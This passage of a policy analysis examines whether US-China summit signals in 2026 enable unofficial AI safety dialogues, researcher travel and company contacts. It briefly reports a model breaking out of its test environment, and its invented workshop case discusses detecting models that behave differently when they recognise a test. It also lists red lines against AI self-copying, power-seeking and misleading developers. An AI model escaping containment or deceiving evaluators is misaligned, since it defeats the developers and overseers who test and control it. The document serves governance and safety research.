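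The other restraints are harder to define. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to counter Chinese espionage, and several of its prosecutions of US-based academics failed. The Council on Foreign Relations describes lasting worry among scholars, stricter university protocols, and pressure on former US officials to avoid engagement with China. It also cites a 2024 Pew survey in which about eight in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of China, for the fifth year in a row.

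Congress adds to the pressure through the House select committee on China, which has investigated American universities' research ties with Chinese institutions. A university president who expects a letter from that committee has reason to discourage a trip even if it is legal.

Americans who travel to China also have to consider how the Chinese authorities will treat them. The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a non-profit that supports academic exchange, says in its *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026) that ambiguity shapes behaviour as much as formal restrictions do. It says scholars of Chinese heritage and people with close family in China are among those more affected. The guidance cites a 2025 working paper which found that research collaboration between Chinese and foreign scholars rose significantly when visa rules eased. Nobody has measured a similar effect from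 a summit statement.

Kimmel, the former diplomat who says leaders' signals give "top-cover", wrote before the September summit. He wanted both presidents to affirm that catastrophic risks from AI require bilateral talks, and ideally to show that their teams had followed up on the May announcement. Like Chan, he was thinking first about the governments' own dialogue, though he added that the work was not for governments alone. The argument extends to think tanks and universities, because a critic who accused their staff of helping Beijing would also have to explain why the president was discussing AI risk with China.

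This cover extends only as far as the president's influence. His words may persuade a nervous donor or a Republican congressman who follows Trump's lead, but they don't amend an export rule or stop a prosecutor. The cover can also disappear. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety when they took office in 2025, only months after Biden and Xi met in Lima. Anyone who relied on Biden's words would have lost that cover within weeks. A Chinese scholar who relies on Xi's words doesn't face a scheduled change of leader, though Xi can also change his mind.

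After the May summit, the US government asked the public to comment on plans for the new US-China Board of Trade. Kimmel suggests that it do the same for AI safety, and ask which work will suffer if the other country's government takes no part. A company lawyer or university administrator could then point to a written request from the government, which would give them firmer cover than a president's remark on television.

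### Why some signals are more believable than others

Governments often gain by appearing more cooperative than they are, so listeners have to judge whether a statement is sincere. A costly signal is believable because its sender would lose something by not meaning it. In the classic work on this problem, the Stanford University political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. "Sinking costs" means spending money up front, for instance by mobilising troops, and "tying hands" means making a public commitment that will hurt the government at home if it backs down. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can enforce. It can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want much the same thing, but rivals have more reason to mislead each other.

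An exemption from travel restrictions can be stronger evidence of a government's intentions than a friendly statement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scholar thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government really wants experts from the two countries to meet. A government that wants this would issue a friendly statement 90 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would still issue it 60 per cent of the time, because friendly words help a summit go smoothly. By Bayes' rule, the statement should raise the scholar's estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. Now suppose the government instead exempts AI safety researchers from its travel restrictions. A government that wants the meetings might do that half the time, and one that doesn't only 5 per cent of the time, since it would be giving up some control. The estimate then rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025),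 or about 91 per cent.

Fearon's theory is about what one government believes about another, and permission inside a country works somewhat differently. When Xi tells Trump that AI must stay under human control, he risks little by saying so, and an American negotiator may learn little from it. But Chinese officials hear the same statement as guidance from a leader who can end their careers. Such a statement can therefore protect a Chinese scholar, provided it covers what the scholar wants to do. The September texts mention only a dialogue between the governments and a channel for incidents, so a cautious official could reasonably decide that they don't cover a private workshop.

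The Fudan analysts proposed their own test of sincerity, the most "readily verifiable" one in their view: whether the two sides could settle their dispute over advanced chips. The events of May show that this test is hard to apply, because one side may see a trap in what the other offers as a concession. During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. That looks like a risky concession, since the chips could help a rival. But the US government required a share of the revenue and wanted the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when the analysts wrote.

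### Ceremony or consent

Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, says that the two leaders and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action" at the September summit. Trump invited the heads of AI companies to a state dinner with Xi rather than to a negotiation. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. Prescott also doubts the incident channel, which he says may amount to an agreement between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng to answer their phones in a crisis.

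The president's other remarks that week made the signal harder to read. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and compared worries about its safety to what he calls hoaxes. After meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But Xi had called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI, and a Chinese researcher who read both accounts would be safer relying on Xi's description of Chinese policy.

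Chan's point about Beijing's consent is the natural reply to Prescott, though Chan did not name him. Prescott is more convincing on whether the summit made AI safer, but Chan is concerned with whether it made further talks possible, and a modest agreement may be enough for that. In War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University accepts parts of both views. He expects the incident channel to be of little use because China has difficulty sharing information in a crisis, and he says the best available outcome is for each side to understand the other's position better. He also reports a Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety is a way to keep China in second place. If Chinese officials share that suspicion, a scholar who is too openly enthusiastic about American safety proposals could still get into trouble after a successful summit.

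### Mixed signals in November 2026

The two governments sent conflicting signals within four days in November. On Monday 16 November, as Trump set off for China, the Commerce Department issued a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere in the world will also need a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). On Tuesday, Beijing called the rule economic coercion, contrary to the "common understandings" between the two countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

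On Wednesday, Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport. Xi had not personally welcomed any other foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On Thursday the chip rule took effect, and Trump told Xi that while they were in charge "we will never have a problem". In his APEC speech earlier that day, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed very careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

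By Fearon's standard, the chip rule was the most costly American signal, because it could lose American companies sales and risked Chinese retaliation just before a summit. Trump gave up nothing by offering compliments. Xi gave up a little more by going to the airport, a courtesy he had withheld from everyone else, but that signal concerned the relationship as a whole. A Chinese official who gave actions more weight than words would conclude that Washington still meant to hold back China's AI industry.

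That conclusion doesn't settle whether experts may meet. The rule restricts only computing power, and a government can sincerely want both a technical lead and fewer accidents. Trump's opposition to global rules doesn't exclude talks between two countries either. Domestic politics may also explain the timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that the Commerce Department was under pressure to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Asked that Monday about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said that you don't want "to insult China just before you get there". The president and the Commerce Department may have been sending different messages.

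Someone deciding whether to attend a workshop can't easily tell whether a government is divided or insincere. In Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability" to "strategic containment". If Chinese officials decide such a shift has happened, they may see an American's advice on making a model safer as part of it.

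### An illustrative case: comparing tests for loss of control

The following case is invented. Two researchers from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and one from a private Chinese AI company want to spend two days in Singapore with an American professor and an engineer from an American AI company. They plan to compare tests for loss of control. Their subjects include how to build a test environment that a model can't break out of and how to detect a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. Sheehan named both subjects at the Brookings event as suitable for technical exchange. The right-hand column gives a judgement based on the evidence above.

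| Approval or check | Who decides | Does a summit statement change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the topic and the foreign contact | The Shanghai laboratory's leaders and party committee | Yes. They can cite the presidents' agreement |
| Permission to travel and release of passports for the laboratory's staff | The laboratory and its supervising authorities | Partly. Approval is less risky, but the rules remain |
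| Permission for the Chinese company's researcher to go abroad | Government agencies, with the employer | Probably not. The restrictions spread after the May summit |
| Chinese law on technology exports and data security | Chinese regulators | No |
| US export controls on technical information | US Commerce Department | No |
| Approval from the American employers | University administrators and company lawyers | Partly. It answers fears of criticism, not legal questions |
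| Criticism from Congress or the press | Members of Congress and journalists | Partly. It works best on the president's allies |
| Large-scale computing power abroad for the Chinese company | US Commerce Department | No. The November rule tightened this |

The group could avoid much of the legal difficulty by discussing only published tests and running no tests together. The remaining decisions would depend mostly on how nervous the people in charge were, and a statement from the presidents could reassure them. But the group would probably have to leave out the Chinese company's researcher, and the American engineer could not describe how unreleased models behaved.

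Some of these checks, such as having a lawyer read the professor's slides before the trip to Singapore, should continue whatever the presidents say at a summit. Sheehan acknowledges that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may indirectly help someone build that ability. He still thinks Americans can share fairly general information about their testing methods, because Chinese companies do far less of this testing and everyone would benefit if they did it better.

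## What unofficial expert dialogues do, and whether they follow summits

An unofficial dialogue on AI usually has two hosts, one from each country. The hosts raise the money, agree on a place and a list of subjects, and each choose their own delegation. The delegations talk off the record for a few days and may publish something afterwards. At least three such series with Chinese and American participants were running before Biden and Xi first agreed to talks on AI in November 2023, so the first summit statement did not create them, though summits may still have helped them. All three kept meeting after the governments' own talks stopped.

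### How a dialogue works

Private donors fund the longest-running series of dialogues, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024), Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl name the funders as the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. The two teams meet in neutral countries, so neither needs a visa from the other's government, though Chinese participants may still need their employers' permission to travel.

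Speaking off the record prevents people outside the room from attributing a remark to the person who made it, but it doesn't stop the other delegation from learning something sensitive. Guest and Williams warn that a participant might even reveal sensitive information on purpose to build trust. Hosts can reduce the danger by choosing subjects carefully. Guest and Williams consider anomaly detection, which means noticing when an AI system is behaving dangerously, one of the fairly safe technical subjects. Better detection methods make a system safer without making it much more capable.

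Hosts who have worked together for years can also settle the agenda before anyone travels, which the governments failed to do for their 2024 talks in Geneva. Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls those talks "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived with different expectations. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue and once worked in government, told Hass that the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than trust.

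Edelman also explained why a government might want such talks. Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, he said, and they have "total deniability" over whatever the experts conclude. A ministry can use the experts' ideas or reject them, but deniability gives it little reason to say where it got an idea, which makes the talks' influence hard to trace.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

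Brookings and CISS have held 14 rounds of dialogue since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The talks began with military uses of AI. By April 2024, the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should obey the laws of war, including distinction (attackers must tell soldiers from civilians) and proportionality (harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain). They had also agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later in Lima, Biden and Xi made much the same statement about nuclear weapons.

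These are general principles, which can hide disagreements. The glossary that the two teams are writing is more exact. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they began with six terms, including lethality, autonomous weapons systems and the interaction between humans and machines. Brookings explains that they compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published instead of writing compromise definitions. The comparison shows where the two governments differ, and officials who have never attended a meeting can use it. By June 2026 each side had published three reports on terminology.

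Experts have also rehearsed crises through scenario exercises, in which participants play officials responding to an invented emergency, such as an attack that may or may not come from a malfunctioning AI system. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) says that experts had clarified terms, reviewed case studies and run simulations in past exchanges. Such exercises can show participants whom they would call in a crisis and what they would wrongly assume. But the experts have published little about what happened in these exercises. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of CISS was still proposing joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, which suggests that they had not become routine.

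The subjects have widened since the first glossary. Xiao writes that US-China track two talks now cover loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the use of AI in biology, along with terminology and confidence-building measures (steps that make each side's behaviour more predictable to the other). Early in 2026 Brookings published a report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors who use AI. On 8 May, MacCarthy and Schonander cited it as evidence of progress while official talks were suspended. A week later, Bessent told CNBC that the planned government talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The timing does not show that he or his staff had read the report.

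Hass says progress in the dialogue has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that achieved a lot. A single meeting could therefore give a misleading impression of the whole series.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) class the series as track two diplomacy, though it is wider than a US-China dialogue, since Canadian and British scientists attend too. Its founders include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. Participants sign a public statement at the end, and the first four made these requests:

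| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should make developers register models above a certain level of capability. Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things |
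| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models stay within red lines, and pay for independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Governments should agree on red lines that others can verify, and invest in systems that are safe by design |

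The Beijing statement comes closest to something an engineer could apply. A laboratory can test whether a model copies itself to another computer without being told to. "Undue" power is much harder to test for, because somebody first has to decide how much power is too much. The Venice statement turned to verification, or how one country could confirm that another is keeping its promises without seeing its secrets. The scientists returned to red lines at later meetings, but they moved from saying what AI systems must not do to asking how anyone could check that those limits were being kept. That shift counts in favour of the series, since a dialogue that achieved nothing would be more likely to issue the same statement every year.

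By the spring of 2024, Chinese experts were discussing some of these ideas, including red lines and minimum funding for safety research, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). However, China's premier, Li Qiang, had spoken about red lines at Davos that January, two months before the Beijing statement. The scientists may have influenced the premier's advisers, or the premier may have made the subject safer for the scientists to discuss, or both.

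### The National Committee and other hosts

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a dialogue on the digital economy with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025 and covered semiconductors and wireless networks as well as AI. Unlike Brookings and CISS, the hosts publish one agreed text, addressed to both governments, and name the delegates.

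The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) shows why so many of these talks begin with vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it doesn't correspond neatly to what an American may mean by "AI security", such as protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The delegates recommended that the two governments start talks on safety and security with a focus on "interoperable" evaluation, in which each country would keep its own tests but make the results comparable. They thought this more realistic in the near term than a single standard.

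They also recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from changes in US-China relations. They cited AI agents as a reason for urgency, months before the incidents that put agents on the presidents' agenda. But these are requests to governments. The text includes no test that a laboratory could run and no method for detecting a forbidden cyberattack.

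The text says track two talks are often "the only functioning venue" for substantive exchange on these subjects. People who run and attend such talks wrote that sentence, so they had some interest in believing it. But it was nearly true of AI safety at the time, because the two governments had held no talks on AI risk for seventeen months.

Other hosts publish less. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes track two dialogues, but he published his advice to the two presidents under his own name, not as a joint text. The Center for Strategic and International Studies runs a dialogue on economics that includes AI. Its China specialist, Scott Kennedy, told KPBS that such talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground for new contacts but can't solve the largest problems by themselves.

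Serving Chinese officials take part in at least one broader series, which began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) summarises a report by the state broadcaster CCTV on the third meeting, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including people from the Asia Society. The delegates planned to discuss political trust and trade as well as cooperation on AI, which leaves little time for the details of testing a model.

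### Diplomats and engineers

Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (June 2024) that most participants in track two talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They argued that this made the talks focus too narrowly on geopolitics and national security. They expected scientists to keep the discussion on shared technical problems, such as safety benchmarks and testing procedures, and thought this would make the talks less political. Sun works at CISS and knows this field first-hand.

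The available figures support him. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two focused on the safety of frontier models. The delegate lists from October 2025 also support him. The National Committee sent eight Americans, led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence. The others included two investors, an insurance executive, a consultant, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy and a technology industry lobbyist. The list identifies none of the eight as an AI researcher or an employee of a company that builds frontier models. The Chinese delegation included more engineers, among them the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, but several of them specialise in chips.

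Tsinghua CISS has since partly answered this complaint in a 2026 Chinese-language commentary. It says that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and in a growing number of track two talks, and that the main obstacle is now political. It advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks. If CISS is right about the obstacle, a former diplomat who knows what Beijing will accept may be more useful than another engineer.

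Both arguments have force, because they apply to different kinds of work. Engineers are needed to judge whether a test for self-copying gives repeatable results, while people who have worked in a government are needed to judge whether it would admit within an hour that one of its companies had lost control of an agent. The International Dialogues are the most technical of the series described here, and the National Committee's is mostly diplomatic and commercial. The Brookings dialogue falls between them. Its teams study technology for national security, and most of its published work concerns definitions and principles.

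*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from a team at Oxford University, recommends dividing the work among governments, companies and unofficial (track two) talks. Governments should discuss national security, including how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Companies should join technical discussions of standards for reliability and for testing under attack. Track two talks should include new approaches to safety and governance. Half-formed ideas are easier to discuss among people who cannot commit their governments to them.

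### The dates compared

The table below puts the main unofficial meetings up to September 2026 beside the leaders' statements on AI and the two official exchanges.

| Date | Leaders and officials | Unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | Brookings and CISS begin their dialogue |
| October 2023 | | First International Dialogue on AI Safety |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to start talks on AI | |
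| February and March 2024 | | Ninth Brookings-CISS meeting, in Munich. Second International Dialogue, in Beijing |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | |
| September and October 2024 | | Third International Dialogue, in Venice. A round of the digital-economy dialogue |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons | |
| January 2025 | | Brookings holds a public webinar with Chinese scholars |
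| July 2025 | | Fourth International Dialogue, in Shanghai |
| Late October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan on the 30th. Only the Chinese readout mentions AI | Eighth round of the digital-economy dialogue, in Beijing |
| 13 to 15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to resume talks on AI | |
| June to August 2026 | | Several track two talks in Shanghai and Beijing. Third meeting of the track 1.5 series |
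| September 2026 | First official exchange since Geneva, then the Washington summit | The National Committee plans its next meeting |

Brookings and CISS had been meeting for four years before Woodside, and the scientists met at Ditchley Park a few weeks before it. The digital-economy dialogue must be older than Woodside too. It held its eighth round in October 2025 and its seventh a year earlier, so even if it held two rounds a year until then, it would have started by 2021. AI company staff also attended some unofficial talks with Chinese experts in 2023. There were enough such events that *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published on 31 October, two weeks before the presidents met, offers advice for people organising them.

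Concordia AI reports that China's unofficial dialogues with the West on AI increased in 2023. Only six weeks of that year remained after the Woodside summit, so most of the increase probably came before it. News of the coming summit may have encouraged some of the increase, as with the surge of informal exchanges that autumn, but it can't explain a dialogue that began in 2019.

The Busan summit is a closer test, because it took place during a dialogue. The delegates had gathered in Beijing two days before Trump met Xi, and the same hosts had organised a round the previous October, so the summit is unlikely to have caused the meeting, but it did affect what the delegates wrote. In their text, they welcome the "détente" from Busan and recommend using it to link track two talks to official ones during 2026. The hosts finished the text after the dialogue, since it mentions a later agreement on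 TikTok. The delegates treated the summit as an opportunity even though, as the newsletter AI Safety in China observed, Washington's account of it had left out AI. A general improvement in relations may matter as much to people in these talks as any particular statement about AI.

### What continued without official talks

The US and Chinese governments held no talks dedicated to AI risk between May 2024 and September 2026, though Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in Lima six months into that period. The clearest test of whether unofficial talks depend on summits is the roughly eighteen months between Lima and the Beijing summit of May 2026. The two countries' presidents met only once in that time, in Busan, and only China's account of the meeting mentioned AI. If unofficial talks needed fresh encouragement from both leaders, they should have faded during those months.

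Brookings and CISS did not meet less often after official talks stopped. They held nine meetings between October 2019 and February 2024, or about one every six and a half months. By June 2026 they had held five more, or at least one every five and a half months or so. The pandemic disrupted the earlier years, which may explain part of the difference.

They also appeared together in public. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is the transcript of a webinar held ten days before Trump returned to office. The speakers included two Chinese scholars, Dong Ting of CISS and Lu Chuanying. Andrew Forrest, the mining billionaire who founded Minderoo, gave opening remarks. Six months later, the scientists of the International Dialogues met in Shanghai.

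Concordia AI's count of 12 track two dialogues also belongs to this period. Kimmel, who reports the figure, doesn't list the dialogues, so it is unclear whether they are single meetings or whole series. Series seem more likely, because Brookings and CISS, the International Dialogues and the National Committee held up to nine meetings between them in the two years after Geneva. If the 12 were single meetings, that would leave only about three for all the other hosts in China and the West combined. Twelve series would be more than the eight that Concordia AI had counted by May 2024, but the earlier count included track 1.5 talks and the later one may not, so the two don't give a reliable rate of growth.

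Scholars could keep talking partly because they did not have to answer for their governments' policies. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Chinese delegation in Geneva rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that official talks tend to stall over such restrictions, and recommends making fuller use of unofficial, or track two, dialogues. A Tsinghua professor may resent the chip controls just as much, but an American professor can't lift them, so the two have less to gain from discussing them.

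This evidence rules out the strongest form of the claim, that unofficial work stops without a summit, but it is weaker evidence on whether the talks were as good as they could have been. All the series that continued were already established. Their hosts knew each other, and their institutions had approved the contact before. A researcher trying to start a new dialogue in 2025 would have had neither advantage. Nobody can count the dialogues that failed to start, or the engineers who declined an invitation. One hint of such losses is that the delegates in Beijing asked the United States to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars of semiconductors and AI, and to avoid refusing them without good reason.

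### What is new since May 2026

None of the series named here began after the May 2026 summit, but people who attend say the mood has changed. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said she joined several track two talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, found them "very substantive", and heard a sense of shared vulnerability from both sides. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said his Chinese counterparts were telling him for the first time that AI was too important not to discuss, even though they did not consider China an equal in some areas. He attributed the shift to advances in the technology and clearer risks, and did not mention the summit.

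Other participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with their dialogues than earlier administrations had been. The president announced official talks in May, but by September his officials were apparently paying less attention to the unofficial ones than Biden's had. If summit signals worked as their supporters expect, those officials should have been asking the experts for advice.

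At least one of the essays published since the summit was written before it. In June, CISS published a collection by Xiao, Sun and others, which its introduction presents as a response to the announcement of official talks. But Xiao's essay mentions Trump's "upcoming visit", so she must have written it before the summit. The announcement gave CISS an occasion to publish the collection, but didn't prompt her to write. Since May, CISS has also released a podcast on what track two can contribute now that official talks are resuming, and Edelman and Xiao have spoken together at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Their institutes had already shared a public platform in January 2025, when there was no summit to encourage them.

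The best example of a summit affecting an unofficial agenda is Sarah Beran's plan for the National Committee to start its discussion of AI from the presidents' words in September. She said participants needed to be confident that the dialogue was "a safe space". The committee already expected to meet within a couple of months, so it would have met without the summit. She expected the summit to make AI easier to raise, which is a believable effect but a smaller one than is usually claimed for summits.

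### Why the dates cannot prove cause

Unofficial meetings are now so frequent that at least one will probably fall soon after any summit by chance. Suppose that four series each meet every six months, on dates unrelated to the summits or to each other. Each series then has a one-half chance of meeting within three months after a summit, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. A dialogue soon after a summit is therefore almost no evidence that the summit caused it. None of the four International Dialogues in the table took place within three months after a meeting between the presidents.

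Even a large increase in safety research after a summit may have other causes. Concordia AI found that researchers in China released an average of six papers a month on frontier AI safety over seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. Biden and Xi met at Woodside close to the boundary between the two periods, but many of the papers released that winter would have been under way before the meeting. A more likely cause is the arrival of capable chatbots, beginning with ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave researchers both a reason to worry and something to test.

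New models can increase interest in a dialogue and also put AI on a summit's agenda. This happened again in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both Bessent and Chinese think tanks. If a model alarms government leaders and academics at the same time, both groups will talk more about AI, even if neither pays attention to the other. Foundations also took more interest in AI's risks as the technology improved, and a grant approved because of a new model might pay for a meeting that happens to follow a summit.

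Chinese participants also receive political signals unrelated to US-China summits. In October 2023 Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. Two weeks later a Chinese vice minister spoke at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China signed the joint declaration. The Woodside meeting followed two weeks after that. A Chinese university that approved a trip the next month could have been responding to any of the three. The same problem affects July 2025, when the scientists met in Shanghai around the time of the World AI Conference. Chinese experts had plenty of political cover that month, all of it from Beijing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes strong central government backing for the conference, opening remarks by Premier Li Qiang, and many workshops and policy dialogues around it.

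The comparison is also difficult because hosts may be more willing to announce a meeting after a friendly summit. An outsider would then see more dialogues even if the number had not changed. Brookings and CISS worked discreetly for years, and Xiao says that talks continued "quietly" while relations were bad.

The hosts could settle some of this by checking their records for when they sent each invitation, when a foundation approved the money, and whether anyone who refused to come in April 2026 accepted in June. Comparing AI with other subjects would also help. If track two talks on AI grew after the May summit while talks on a subject the presidents hadn't mentioned stayed the same, a general improvement in relations could not explain the difference, although a new AI model still could.

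## Contacts between AI companies and technical institutes

Few participants in the dialogues described so far build frontier models, and the people who build them know things that a diplomat or a professor can't find out alone. An engineer at an AI company has seen how a model behaved halfway through training and which safeguards failed before release, and may know about unannounced models. Singer calls the companies the world's foremost experts on their own products. He thinks the US government should work closely with them before talking to China, both to keep the discussion realistic and to avoid giving away secrets. He adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind. A company might recommend the tests that its models pass most easily.

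Governments have some knowledge of how frontier AI models fail, but mostly because the companies let them have it. According to Asia Society's analysts, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI under voluntary agreements. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, many of the people in China with the most technical knowledge work at private research institutes that can't make a company hand over its newest model or its internal logs. If only officials from the two governments meet, they will lack much of the available knowledge about how these models fail.

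AI companies and technical institutes in the US and China can exchange information directly, run similar tests without talking to each other, or sign the same commitments. The claim that summits enable unofficial safety work mainly concerns direct exchange, because companies and institutes can copy a published test without a president's approval.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

On 11 January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024), a summary of that report, lists misinformation and threats to social cohesion among the subjects discussed. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises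 in conflict regions, convened the meetings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. DailyAI reports that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part either. American engineers could therefore learn about a Tsinghua professor's fears, but not about the test results of Baidu's models.

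Both meetings came before Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November, so company staff did not need a summit statement on AI to talk to Chinese experts. But governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. When officials know about a private meeting and don't object, they already give the participants some protection, without involving a president. The meetings' results are less clear. Participants said they could discuss the risks and encourage investment in safety research, but nobody has publicly traced a shared test or procedure to the talks in Geneva.

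### Shared promises and parallel work

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and one of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. The signatories promised to decide in advance how much risk of severe harm would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They made these promises to the public and to the host governments, South Korea and Britain, and the promises don't require Zhipu's engineers to speak to engineers at OpenAI, another signatory.

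In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed similar safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams and to test their models by trying to make them misbehave. But only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI finding cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

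Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese developers don't add much voluntary testing for extreme risks because they already have to meet many government requirements. American developers, he said, have historically faced few requirements and put more effort into voluntary tests. If he is right, the gap in voluntary testing comes from domestic regulation, and talking with an American company would not close it by itself.

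The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with other governments' AI safety institutes, could in principle also talk to CAISI. It launched in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the former vice minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. But Asia Society's analysts count it among several emerging technical networks, and say that Beijing still hasn't clearly empowered any body to evaluate frontier models.

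CAISI has political difficulties of its own. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. Asia Society's analysts say it would also be an awkward diplomatic partner for China, because its work includes assessing Chinese companies' models for the US government.

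The best example of parallel work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 published an analysis of risks from frontier models, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results close to his own company's. Similar results from competing laboratories make it more likely that the tests measure something real, although the two were not fully independent, since both could read the same published research. Clark could make the comparison without any contact, by reading what the laboratory had published.

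Work of this kind was growing well before the presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to another figure from Concordia AI, reported in The Korea Times.

### Contacts since May 2026

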